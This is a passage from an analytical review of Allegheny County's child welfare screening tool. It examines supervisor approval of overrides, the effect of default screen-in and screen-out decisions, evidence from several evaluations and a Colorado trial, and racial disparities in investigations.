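The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the approval rule because much else differs. Douglas County's caseworkers decided in groups, under an established SDM process, and were recorded soon after the tool was introduced. They also knew that researchers were recording them. Even there, one team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers might have deferred more to the tool if they had expected supervisors to challenge their decisions routinely.

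### The case for a second signature, and the case against

No published study compares similar high-scoring reports with and without the approval requirement, so the arguments for and against it rest on reasoning and on evidence about related questions. Some of that evidence is fairly good.

The best reason for requiring a supervisor's approval is that a second person may catch a mistake. For example, each staff member, judging alone, might close 80 percent of the high-scoring reports on safe families and 20 percent of those on children in danger. If two people had to agree independently to close a report, the county would close 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) of the reports on safe families and 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) of those on children in danger. Wrongful closures would fall by four-fifths, but 16 more of every 100 safe families with high scores would face an investigation. A county most concerned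 with preventing child deaths would probably accept that trade.

The gain shrinks as the two judgements become more alike. A supervisor who approves whatever the screener proposes leaves the figures at 80 and 20 percent and adds only paperwork. Supervisors have little time to form a separate view. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six and a half minutes each, while also answering the researchers' questions. A quick decision can still be careful, and supervisors can send a report back and have the screener call the reporter again. But nobody has published how often supervisors refuse override requests, which would help show whether approval is routine.

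The screener and the supervisor also see the same high-risk notice. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of giving supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later maltreatment reports fell, so the supervisors' response seems to have helped on average. But the results also show that supervisors respond to high scores, so a wrong score may push the screener and the supervisor in the same direction.

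Another argument for the approval step is that it could make screening more consistent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that senior screeners in Allegheny County persistently screen in more reports than their junior colleagues, so a family's chance of an investigation can depend on which screener takes the call. A few supervisors reviewing the work of many screeners could reduce this variation, and more uniform practice was one of the administrators' aims for the tool. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that decisions had become a little more consistent since the tool was introduced. That is one person's impression of the tool as a whole rather than the approval step, and supervisors may differ from each other as much as screeners do.

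A written reason can protect a family from a careless second investigation and help the county find faults in the model, if someone uses it. The complaints about unread narratives suggest that written reasons were not helping the county find faults very well when Kawakami and colleagues visited. Staff who expect nobody to read their reasons will presumably write as little as they can.

Sharing responsibility should make it easier for a screener to recommend closing a worrying report, since she will not take the blame alone if something goes wrong. But supervisors may have a reason to let the default screen-in stand even when they think the family is safe, because their signed override would be on file if the child later died.

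There is some evidence of general caution, but not of this particular fear. Eiermann and colleagues cite the wider Douglas County trial, in which caseworkers who saw the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that concern about missing a child in danger may be the reason, but the trial did not measure motives. One could test for the fear in Allegheny County by checking whether overrides become rarer in the months after a child's death makes the news.

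The approval step also gives more influence to a supervisor who did not take the call. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners work out what is happening in a family partly from their phone conversations. A screener may suspect that a caller is retaliating against a former partner, or has misread a custom from another culture. Supervisors get much of this second-hand, though their experience may make them better placed to judge it. All four supervisors in the interviews had at least five years in their current post, compared with four of the nine screeners.

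Sharing an office makes up for some of the supervisor's distance from the call. Staff overhear one another's calls and talk through puzzling scores, even though the procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to each report. When the teacher says that the school has put the mother in touch with a food bank, the screener can write that down. But the supervisor will probably learn whether the teacher sounded relieved or doubtful only by talking with the screener.

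## What a default adds to showing the score

A county could show its staff a risk score without attaching a default to it, but Allegheny County introduced both together. A change in screening decisions after the launch could therefore be due to the score, the default or the new procedures introduced with them.

A clean test would randomly assign reports to three groups. Staff would see no score for the first group, only the score for the second, and the score with a default for the third. The difference between the second and third groups would show what the default adds. Nobody appears to have run this test. Two evaluations of the AFST compare no score with a score and a default, and a trial in Colorado compares no score with a score alone.

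### The first evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, studied Version 1 by comparing about 31,000 children on GPS reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They used an interrupted time series, fitting a line to the monthly rates before the launch and checking whether later rates jumped away from that line or followed a different slope. They also used a regression to compare children before and after the launch, adjusting for differences in age, race, household and risk category.

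The evaluators counted an investigation as accurate if the county went on to act on the case or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. Both measures are rough: after a malicious second call, for example, a correct closure counts as an error and a needless investigation counts as accurate.

After adjustment, the share of investigated children whose investigation was accurate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, or about 24 more children a month. The share of accurate closures slipped from 84.7 to 83.5 percent, which could be chance. The time series shows a larger gain at first, with investigation accuracy jumping by about 10 points at the launch. It then lost ground against the earlier trend by 0.28 points a month, which would have left a gain of about 6 points by March 2018:

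10.2 − (15 × 0.28) = 6.0.

The monthly loss was not statistically significant, so the gain may have lasted better than this.

The tool did not obviously add to investigators' workload. The share of children screened in had been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before the launch and was flat afterwards. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince credit the tool and its accompanying policies with halting the fall. They may be right, but the share might have levelled off anyway, since it could not have kept falling by more than 5 points a year for long.

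A default should make screeners' decisions more alike, at least on high-scoring reports. Among the 11 screeners who handled at least 350 reports both before and after the launch, the evaluators found no significant change in how much results varied. But the test had little statistical power, and it excluded the other screeners, whose screen-in rate diverged widely from that of the 11. Both groups screened in 48 percent of children before the launch. Afterwards, the 11 screened in 53 percent and the others 36 percent. These figures are unadjusted, so the gap may reflect differences in the reports each group handled.

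The 2019 results can't separate the effect of the default from the effects of the other changes the county made at the launch. The share of high-scoring reports screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent, but the label probably explains only part of that rise, because the software fault kept it off most of those reports.

### A jump at the cutoff

The second evaluation is more useful because it reports results by risk group. In 2023, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same pre-tool period with the period after 26 October 2019, when the county widened the low-risk protocol. They treated reports on a child within 14 days of each other as one episode, though more than 95 percent of episodes contained a single report. To compare similar children, they also calculated the scores that the later model would have given the earlier families.

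The table gives the adjusted chance that staff screened in a child on a GPS report. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| Risk group | What staff saw in the later period | Before any tool | Later period | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | A notice, with a default to close | 33.0% | 25.5% | −7.4 |
| Low | A score from 1 to 9 | 33.6% | 29.0% | −4.6 |
| Medium | A score from 10 to 14 | 44.6% | 40.8% | −3.9 |
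| High | A score from 15 to 20, with no default | 52.8% | 51.6% | −1.2 |
| High-risk protocol | A notice, with a default to investigate | 55.8% | 77.2% | +21.4 |

The high group consists mainly of families scoring 15 to 17, since a higher score triggers the protocol unless every child is above the age limit. Staff could see that these families had high scores, but they investigated them about as often as before. In the next group up, the chance of an investigation rose by 21 percentage points. If staff had responded only to the information in the score, the change from one group to the next would probably have been more gradual.

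This is the best evidence that the default itself changes decisions, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Children with scores of 18 to 20 have higher predicted risk than those with scores of 15 to 17, and staff may respond strongly only to the highest scores. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the scale. Investigators' time is also limited, so the additional investigations under the protocol may have left less time to investigate families in the high group, which would make the contrast look larger than the default's own effect.

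The longer manuscript on workload addresses part of this problem by holding the score constant, and estimates that the odds of screening in were 1.85 times as high under the protocol. In the table, which does not adjust for the score, the odds under the protocol are about 3.2 times those in the high group. The two sources cover different years and families, but the gap between their estimates suggests that higher scores account for some of the increase in screen-ins under the protocol.

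Another policy change, in July 2019, required staff to open a full investigation of most new reports on families who already had an open case or investigation. Before September 2017, staff had usually screened such reports out. The evaluators adjusted for this change. It also applied at any score, so it would not readily explain a rise in one risk group alone.

The low-risk protocol seems to have had a weaker effect than the high-risk one. Before the tool, staff closed about 44 of every 100 reports that would have fallen under the high-risk protocol, and the later figures imply that about 21 of those closures became investigations. Staff investigated 33 of every 100 reports that would have fallen under the low-risk protocol, and only 7 of those investigations became closures. The investigation rate also fell by nearly 5 points in the low group, which had no default, so the low-risk default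 may have added very little.

One likely reason is that the high-risk default is harder to undo. The difference between the two results suggests the approval and paperwork matter more than the preset decision on the screen. But staff may also resist a default to close because they worry about missing a child in danger, and the evaluation cannot separate the two explanations.

### Fewer overrides, and what followed them

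The 2023 evaluation also contains the closest thing to a published concurrence rate for the later tool. Before adjustment, staff screened in 82 percent of children under the high-risk protocol and closed the reports on the other 18 percent. Under Version 1, supervisors closed 39 percent of mandatory screen-ins, so overrides seem to have become much less common, which is consistent with staff telling Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

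The figures are not directly comparable because the 82 percent counts children rather than reports and includes families with an open case, whose new reports staff usually had to investigate. Excluding those families would lower the figure, but it would fall to Version 1's 61 percent only if about nine in ten of all children with an open case were in the high-risk group, even if staff investigated every one of them. The rate may also have been higher because staff had more capacity to investigate when reports fell sharply during the pandemic.

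Although there were fewer overrides, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write in an appendix that staff still "frequently" override both defaults. Staff screened in 19 percent of the children under the low-risk protocol and closed reports under the high-risk protocol at about the same rate.

According to the evaluation's tables, staff used overrides to close high-risk reports on 928 children. Of these children, 2.8 percent entered care within 180 days, compared with 9.3 percent of the 4,185 children whose reports staff investigated. New reports were almost as common in the closed group (36 percent) as in the investigated group (40 percent).

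The lower removal rate is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the lack of an investigation, which makes early removal less likely. A better comparison is with reports that staff closed before the tool existed and that the protocol would have covered. Of the children in those reports, 7.1 percent entered care within 180 days. The rate for closed reports therefore fell by about 60 percent, while the rate for investigated reports fell by about a quarter. It looks as though staff used to close some of the most worrying high-scoring reports and now mostly investigate them, so the children in the remaining overrides are a safer group.

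The evaluators could not adjust these figures because they cover only about 26 removals in the later period. The pandemic may also have affected how often courts removed children. Still, the figures are the most direct published evidence on whether overrides are right, and they support the supervisors' decisions.

### Did the extra investigations find anything?

A default could increase investigations without helping anyone if it mostly sends investigators to families that staff had good reason to leave alone. One sign of this would be a fall in the share of investigated families that the county accepts for services, which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found. After adjustment, the county accepted 40 percent of children investigated on GPS reports before the tool and 32 percent in the later period. For children under the high-risk protocol, the share fell from 48.5 to 38.7 percent.

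Some of this came from a rule change unrelated to screening. Until March 2019, the county automatically accepted a family for services if the investigation reached its sixtieth day. After that, an investigation still unfinished on day 60 ended without services, and acceptances dropped noticeably. The evaluators excluded investigations that lasted 60 days or more, which removes the direct effect, but investigators may also have changed how they handled cases as the deadline approached.

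Acceptances also fell after CPS investigations, where the score plays no part in screening. They fell by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 8 points for GPS. Because acceptance was less common after CPS investigations to begin with, the proportional falls were nearly the same, at 18 percent for CPS and 20 percent for GPS. Other changes might therefore explain about half of the GPS fall if it is measured in points, or almost all of it if it is measured as a proportion.

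The evaluators tentatively attribute only part of the decrease to other policy changes. The county calls those changes the likely cause in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for judging the default, as a rough calculation shows.

Of every 100 children who meet the high-risk protocol, staff investigated about 56 before the tool, and the county accepted 27 for services. In the later period, staff investigated 77 and the county accepted 30. If nothing else had changed, the 21 additional investigations would have led to about 3 additional acceptances, a rate of 13 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for the investigations staff had chosen themselves. The default would then have been sending investigators mostly to families who did not need the county's help.

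If acceptances would have fallen by 18 percent without the tool, as they did for CPS reports, the original 56 investigations would have led to only 22 acceptances. That would leave about 8 for the 21 additional investigations, or 36 percent. The rate for the families staff would have chosen anyway would be about 40 percent, so the additional investigations would have led to acceptances nearly as often.

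Neither calculation is conclusive, because both assume that the adjusted percentages from separate regressions can be combined in this way. But they show how much the estimated effect depends on the trend the county would have followed without the tool. Even the direction of the change depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted acceptance rate for the high-risk group rose slightly, from 48 to 51 percent. This is probably because connecting a report to an existing case counts as acceptance, and staff were now investigating more reports on families with open cases.

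The removal figures are similarly hard to interpret. After adjustment, the share of children removed within 180 days of a GPS investigation fell from 8.0 to 5.3 percent, with the largest drop under the high-risk protocol. The county suggests that the tool may have contributed, noting that the decrease after CPS investigations was smaller and not statistically significant. But the p-value it cites, 0.801, comes from the unadjusted comparison, in which CPS removals rose very slightly. After adjustment, they fell by a third, the same proportion as GPS removals.

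The default does not seem to have led to more removals. Before the tool, 9.7 percent of the children who met the protocol entered care within 180 days, counting both investigated and closed reports. Afterwards, 8.2 percent did, although staff were investigating many more of them. The pandemic and the general fall in removals make it impossible to say what the figure would have been without the default.

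### A score without a default

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happens when staff see a score but no default. They worked with a large Colorado county other than Douglas. Teams of about five people there, each led by at least one supervisor, met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The tool scored children much as the AFST does.

The county had no presumption in favour of investigating high scores. Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but didn't require it, and staff learned in training not to decide on the score alone. State law might require an investigation of a sexual abuse report even if the family had no history. A family with a long history might score 20, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation did not meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect.

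The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned each household, so a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. For roughly half the families, the team could look up the scores after hearing the full allegation read out. For the others, the screen showed no score. Teams wrote down the scores in at least 73 percent of cases where they were available.

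Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records, which, unlike acceptances and removals, do not depend on the agency's decisions. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer injury-related hospital admissions, a drop of 0.034 per child from a base of 0.166. The p-value was 0.068, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, including visits for injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six components before the trial, but not the index. All six components fell, though none of the declines was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. For about a tenth of the families who were supposed to get a score, the team tried to see it but couldn't because the tool was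 temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as the control group, which supports the result.

The overall number of investigations stayed level, so the benefit did not come from investigating more families. It did not come from following the score either. Teams investigated high-scoring families about as often with the tool as without it, and in both cases they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring families than low-scoring ones.

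Grimon and Mills explain this by distinguishing a family's level of risk from the benefit of another investigation. A high score mostly reflects a long history with the agency. About 30 percent of the children with the top score had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might add little. The score also summarised the family's past, which freed the team to think about the new allegation and whether anything had changed. Notes from team meetings fit this account, since teams discussed family structure and changing circumstances more when the score was available.

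If that explanation is right, a default to investigate could undermine the benefit, because it pushes staff towards families with the highest predicted risk, whether or not an investigation would help them. The researchers also simulated requiring investigations above a threshold, and conclude that staff using the score as they saw fit probably did better. Unlike that strict requirement, however, Allegheny County's rule allows overrides.

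Comparing the two counties gives only a rough idea of what the default adds, because they differ in other ways. Staff in Allegheny County investigated many more high-scoring families with a score and a default, while teams in Colorado, who had only a score, did not investigate more. The Colorado teams also decided in groups, investigated only about 30 percent of reports, and used a tool that did not take account of the current allegation.

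The Northampton County evaluation also found that a score can change what happens to high-risk families even when there is no default. The lack of a response in one Colorado county is therefore not a reliable guide to what Allegheny County's supervisors would do if the default were removed. The Colorado trial does not show that removing the default would reduce injuries either, because no group in the trial had a default.

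### Blame for a mistake

A default can influence a decision even if it tells staff nothing new about the family. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that a recommendation can affect a judge's decision independently of the prediction behind it. This is partly because the recommendation changes who is blamed for an error. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge. If the system recommended release, the judge can share that blame with the people who designed it.

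At a child welfare hotline, the error most likely to draw public blame is closing a report on a child who is later seriously harmed. A low-risk default makes closing a report somewhat easier to defend, while a high-risk default makes it harder. A supervisor who leaves the high-risk default in place can say that county policy called for an investigation.

On this reasoning, both defaults should change decisions, and the direction of the results in Allegheny County is consistent with that. The high-risk default had a much larger effect, perhaps because it adds to supervisors' existing fear of blame, while the low-risk default offers too little protection from blame to overcome that fear. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they feared criticism, which fits this explanation.

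Bail judges and hotline supervisors face different risks. A judge decides alone and in public, while a supervisor's decision becomes visible mainly if something goes wrong. The Kentucky results show that a recommendation can have an effect on decisions beyond that of the score, but they don't show how large that effect is at a hotline.

### Comparing reports on either side of the cutoff

The cutoff allows a stronger test than comparing one year with another. Families scoring just below 18 should be much like families scoring just above it, except that the second group faces a default. If the chance of an investigation jumps at the cutoff, the default probably caused it. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. Researchers can use the same jump to study whether an investigation helps children, by checking whether injuries or removals also change abruptly at the cutoff.

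Overrides complicate the second use. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff investigate 52 percent of reports just below the cutoff and 77 percent just above it. Within a year, 4.0 percent of children just below it go to hospital with an injury, compared with 3.5 percent just above it. The default has raised investigations by 25 points and lowered injuries by half a point. If the default affects injuries only by causing more investigations, the effect of each additional investigation is

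(3.5 − 4.0) ÷ (0.77 − 0.52) = −2 percentage points.

Dividing by the jump is necessary because the default changed the screening decision for only some reports. Of every 100 reports just above the cutoff, staff would have investigated 52 without the default, and supervisors closed another 23 despite it. The estimate describes the remaining 25, whose families were investigated because of the default. It does not measure whether investigations helped the families in the 52 reports or would have helped those in the 23.

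Leaving out the overridden reports and comparing only the investigated ones would bias the comparison, because supervisors choose which reports to close. If they are good at picking out safe families, the children left above the cutoff would be in more danger than those below it, and investigations would seem to do harm.

Frequent overrides also make the result less precise. If staff investigated 62 percent of reports above the cutoff, the jump would shrink from 25 points to 10. The same effect per investigation would then lower injuries by 0.2 points instead of 0.5, and a researcher would need about six times as many reports to detect it equally well. Version 1 would be especially hard to study this way because of the software fault.

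The score also has only 20 steps, so families scoring 17 and 18 may differ in ways that matter. Researchers would do better to use the predicted probability behind the score, which the county could supply. They would also have to check that screeners don't move families below the cutoff through their choice of allegation. An unusual number of reports just under the cutoff would be a sign of this. The results would apply only near the cutoff, so they could not show whether a default makes sense for a family far above it.

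Lacey and colleagues have been studying the effects of investigations at this threshold since at least 2024. Grimon and Mills still describe that study as ongoing in the February 2026 version of their paper. The most important question about the default is whether the families it sends to investigators are better off as a result, and the study's results would bear on that.

The county created another useful comparison on 26 October 2019, when it extended the low-risk protocol to families with younger children and slightly higher scores. Before the change, staff reviewing a household with a nine-year-old and a highest score of 8 saw the number and had no default, but afterward they saw a notice and the software set the decision to "screen out". The model had not changed, so a sudden drop in investigations of such families would be evidence of what the default and its notice added to the score.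 The 2023 evaluation does not make this comparison, because its later period begins the day after the change.

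## Effects on Black families and families with disabilities

Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of the reports to its hotline involve a Black child. A screening rule can change how often a report leads to an investigation, but not who gets reported.

Two studies seem to conflict on whether the AFST widens or narrows racial gaps. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues found that hotline staff narrowed the racial gap that would have resulted from following the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a July 2026 paper in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, found that the tool reduced the racial gap in decisions staff had made without it.

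### Staff compared with the score alone

Cheng and her colleagues considered a hypothetical rule that used only the score to decide which GPS reports to investigate. Every child on a report scoring 15 to 20 would be investigated, and all other reports would be closed. They chose 15 because the tool's high-risk band starts there and because the rule would have led to investigations of about as many children as staff investigated. They compared the rule's results with staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018.

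After Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues published their original analysis, the county sent them a better dataset, with fewer duplicate records and a more reliable marker for families with active cases. They reran the figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The table shows the share of children screened in, with gaps in percentage points.

| Who decides | Black, original data | White, original data | Gap | Black, corrected data | White, corrected data | Gap |
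|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The score alone | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In both datasets, using the score alone would have produced a gap between Black and white children more than twice as large as the one staff produced. The corrected data weaken this comparison, because the hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of almost 60 percent of these children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. But a stricter rule would not have removed the gap. In the corrected data, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children met the cutoff for the mandatory label, a gap of 11.7 points.

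It would be easy to conclude that staff went easier on Black families with high scores. The original figures suggest otherwise. Out of every 100 Black children, the rule would have investigated 71. Staff closed the reports on 22 of those and investigated 13 children whom the rule would have left alone. Out of every 100 white children, the rule would have investigated 51. Staff closed the reports on 18 of those and investigated about 20 others. (The paper's text gives this last figure as 29.5, but only 19.5 fits its totals.)

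More than half of the narrowing therefore came from investigating white children with lower scores, and less than half from closing reports on Black children with high scores.

Staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children both above and below the cutoff. They investigated 69 percent of high-scoring Black children and 65 percent of high-scoring white children. Among children with lower scores, the figures were 45 and 40 percent. Score differences within the high and low groups may explain some of this. The overall gap still shrank because most of it came from the score, which staff followed only loosely. A smaller gap is not proof of better judgement, because a hotline that decided every report by coin toss would have no racial gap.

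Interviews with 13 staff in July 2021 fit this reading. Most did not describe trying to close a racial gap, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they allowed for bias in who gets reported. One of them, reviewing a report on a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings, believed the boy's dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white.

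### Staff before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues asked how the gap changed when the county introduced the tool. They used GPS reports from 2010 to September 2019 and classed a report as Black if at least one child on it was Black, and as white if it had no Black child and at least one white one. Their basic estimate is a difference in differences:

change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before).

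Without adjustment, the screen-in rate fell by about 4.0 percentage points for reports involving Black families and 0.7 points for those involving white families, which narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The researchers also compared reports with the same score, adjusting for the allegation, the type of reporter, the children's ages and the number of children. In that comparison, the 6.4-point gap narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

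The racial gap in screen-in rates changed most among reports scoring 18 to 20. Before the tool, staff were 9.2 percentage points more likely to screen in a report in this group if it involved a Black family rather than a white one. After staff began using it, the gap narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65 percent. These main results match those in the researchers' 2024 draft.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST and, in the published version, disclose interests in Social Data Analytics, a consulting company. That is a reason to look for support elsewhere, which is mixed. In the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, the gap narrowed only slightly, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Fogliato and colleagues found that the launch did not significantly reduce or widen racial disparities. Stapleton told a reporter, in an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, that the tool was "not decreasing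 the impact among Black families". His own figures support this for the first two years, since staff screened in 50.5 percent of Black children before the launch and 50.2 percent after it.

The studies cover different years. Rittenhouse and her co-authors count reports and follow them for longer, while the Stapleton figures are counts of children. The starting year probably does not explain the disagreement, because the adjusted estimate barely changes when the researchers start in 2013 instead of 2010.

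The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers found no consistent trend before the launch, which supports this assumption. But in their year-by-year results, the overall gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, and the reduction lasted only among high-scoring reports.

### Why both findings can hold

Cheng and her colleagues compare staff who use the score with the score alone, while Rittenhouse and her co-authors compare them with the same office before it had the score. Both findings are correct if the gap is widest with the score alone, narrower with staff alone and narrowest with staff who use the score. The corrected gaps of 17.9, 7.8 and 7.1 points follow that order, though the last two are close.

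Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the score alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use the tool without human judgment. They are right, so their own comparison is the better guide to whether the county should have adopted the tool. The theoretical comparison is still useful for thinking about overrides, because a rule that is hard to override brings the office somewhat closer to using the score alone.

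The studies also measure the racial gap differently. One compares all reported Black and white children, while the most striking result in the other compares families with similar scores. A county can narrow one gap and widen the other. If it investigates every family scoring 18 or more by default, it treats families with the same high score the same way whatever their race. But Black families have such scores more often, so they are investigated more often.

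Neither gap is necessarily unfair. If reported Black children are in danger more often, perhaps because their families are poorer, a hotline that treats every child correctly will investigate a larger share of them. To allow for this, Rittenhouse and her co-authors compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment, using placement in care within six months as a proxy. On that measure, staff were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to screen in reports about Black children before the tool was introduced and 6.2 to 7.2 points more likely afterwards. The estimates are ranges because reports were not randomly assigned to screeners.

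### How much credit the default deserves

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the high-risk protocol. The effect is concentrated among high scores, which supports this explanation, because a general trend at the hotline could produce that pattern only if it were strongest in the group the rule targets. The narrowing among high scores also appeared in their separate analysis of July to September 2019, when staff saw scores from the model version used in the study.

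But the high-scoring group only approximates the reports that carried a default. The researchers sorted reports by recalculated Version 3 scores rather than the scores screeners saw, and the software fault makes the mismatch worse. For the first 17 of the 38 months after the launch, fewer than a third of the reports that met the cutoff displayed the label. The researchers describe the fault as affecting a small fraction of reports, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

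The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because a default that applies regardless of race should narrow the gap by the same proportion as it reduces closures. Suppose that before the tool, staff closed 40 of every 100 high-scoring Black reports and 49 of every 100 white ones. If the default turned half of the closures in each group into investigations, staff would close 20 and 24.5, and the gap would fall from 9 points to 4.5. The estimates in earlier sections put the reduction in closures at between a third and a half. A 65 percent narrowing would require the default to have reversed a larger share of closures for white families than for Black families, or something else to have helped.

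The default to investigate can explain only part of the overall narrowing. A default adds investigations, but the total gap narrowed mainly because staff investigated a smaller share of reports about Black families. If about a quarter of reports are in the top-scoring group, the 6.0-point narrowing in that group accounts for roughly 1.5 of the 3.1 points by which the gap narrowed among reports with similar scores. The rest came from families with lower scores, most of whom were not subject to a default.

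In the Colorado trial, staff saw a score without any default. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced the over-representation of Black children among low-scoring families under investigation, so information alone may have been enough for those families. They suggest that a low score led staff to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. Black children made up only about 4 percent of the children involved with that agency, so the result may not apply in Pittsburgh. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that giving supervisors a score widened racial disparities.

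### What easier or harder overrides would do

Cheng and her colleagues favour easy overrides. They warn that even "soft" automation, such as the mandatory screen-in, could discourage useful disagreement with the score. Rittenhouse and her colleagues think the protocol limits the influence of human bias on high-scoring reports, which would favour a firm default. Their conclusion contrasts the AFST with tools that lack a "binding default", although supervisors can and do close high-scoring reports.

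The effect of abolishing overrides on the overall gap depends on which families' reports supervisors close. In the corrected figures, 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children met the cutoff. If supervisors closed the reports on 20 percent of the children in each group who met it, abolishing overrides would add 6.5 investigations for every 100 Black children and 4.2 for every 100 white children, widening the overall gap by 2.3 points.

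The result changes if supervisors are more likely to close flagged reports on white families. Suppose they close 15 percent of the flagged reports on Black children and 24 percent of those on white children. Abolishing overrides would then add about 5 investigations per 100 children in each group, so the overall gap would barely change. In general, stricter limits on overrides narrow the overall gap only if supervisors override flags on white families more than 1.56 times as often as flags on Black families (32.5 ÷ 20.8).

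The county has not published override rates by race, but Fogliato and colleagues found no difference between groups in how often staff overrode the tool. If that still holds, making overrides harder would treat families with equal scores more alike but widen the overall gap between Black and white families. Making overrides easier would do the reverse. The county would have to decide which disparity matters more, based on how much it trusts a high score to mean the same thing for Black and white families.

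### Mistakes in each group

The published paper gives error rates by race, as a share of all GPS reports.

| Type of error | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered care within six months | 3.02% | 2.70% | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Investigated, but no child entered care within six months | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

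Every error rate fell after the launch. Rittenhouse and colleagues stress that missed removals fell by 22 percent for white reports and 11 percent for Black ones, and suggest that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigators' caseload. The absolute drop was almost the same for both groups, at about three missed removals per 1,000 reports. Black reports still had more errors of every kind, and their rate of missed removals rose from 2.0 to 2.3 times the white rate.

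The averages hide a tradeoff among high-scoring reports. Missed removals fell for both races, but investigations without a later removal became more common, as one would expect from a default to investigate. The researchers think the tradeoff was worthwhile, though families who went through the additional investigations might disagree.

The error rate falls even among high scores when the researchers count an investigation as mistaken only if nobody substantiated an allegation. This suggests that the additional investigations found real problems. But the same measure rose by about 9 to 11 points for CPS reports, which the tool does not affect, so investigators' standards or record-keeping may have been changing, perhaps differently for the two classes of report.

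The racial gap in removals also shrank by 1.9 percentage points. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 3.7 points more likely than reports about white children to lead to a removal within three months. Using CPS reports as a comparison group gives a reduction of 1.7 points, which is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Removal as a measure of harm

Most of these error rates rely on removal as the sign that a child was in danger. In its 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that the model estimates the probability of "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a removal. Several staff interviewed by Cheng and colleagues did not equate removal with danger. Two caseworkers said children often enter care without any concern about abuse or neglect, for instance when a teenager refuses to go home after a fight with a parent. Others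 said many children in real danger never need to leave home.

One caseworker objected that the agency's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". A high score leads to an investigation, which makes a removal possible, and the removal then counts as evidence that the score was right. A judge's approval provides some check, but the judge relies heavily on the agency's findings.

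The problem is worse if the agency removes Black children more readily. Suppose that 3 in every 100 reported children are in serious danger, whatever their race, and that caseworkers remove all of them. Suppose they also needlessly remove 1 in every 100 reported Black children. A model trained on these records would give Black families higher risk scores, even without race as a predictor, by using other records that differ between the groups. Each needless removal would also make the investigation that led to it look justified, so the measured rate of mistaken investigations would be too low for Black families.

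Rittenhouse and her co-authors cite Michigan research that found that reports on Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports on white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The Michigan researchers attributed up to 19 percent of that difference to hotline screeners, so most of it arose elsewhere in the system.

The Allegheny County study assumes that every child removed from home is truly a victim. It acknowledges in an endnote that this may not always be so, but argues that the tool probably did not change how often removals are mistaken. If that is right, mistaken removals do not undermine the study's comparisons over time, but they still undermine comparisons between Black and white families, because a constant bias would distort the two groups' error rates by different amounts.

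Even comparisons of overall accuracy can reverse when data are corrected. Cheng and her colleagues first found that the score alone would have been correct for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent, counting both removals and quick new reports. With the corrected data, the score's figure fell to 48.4 percent and the staff's rose to 50.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the conclusion that the tool was more accurate than staff.

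### Families with disabilities

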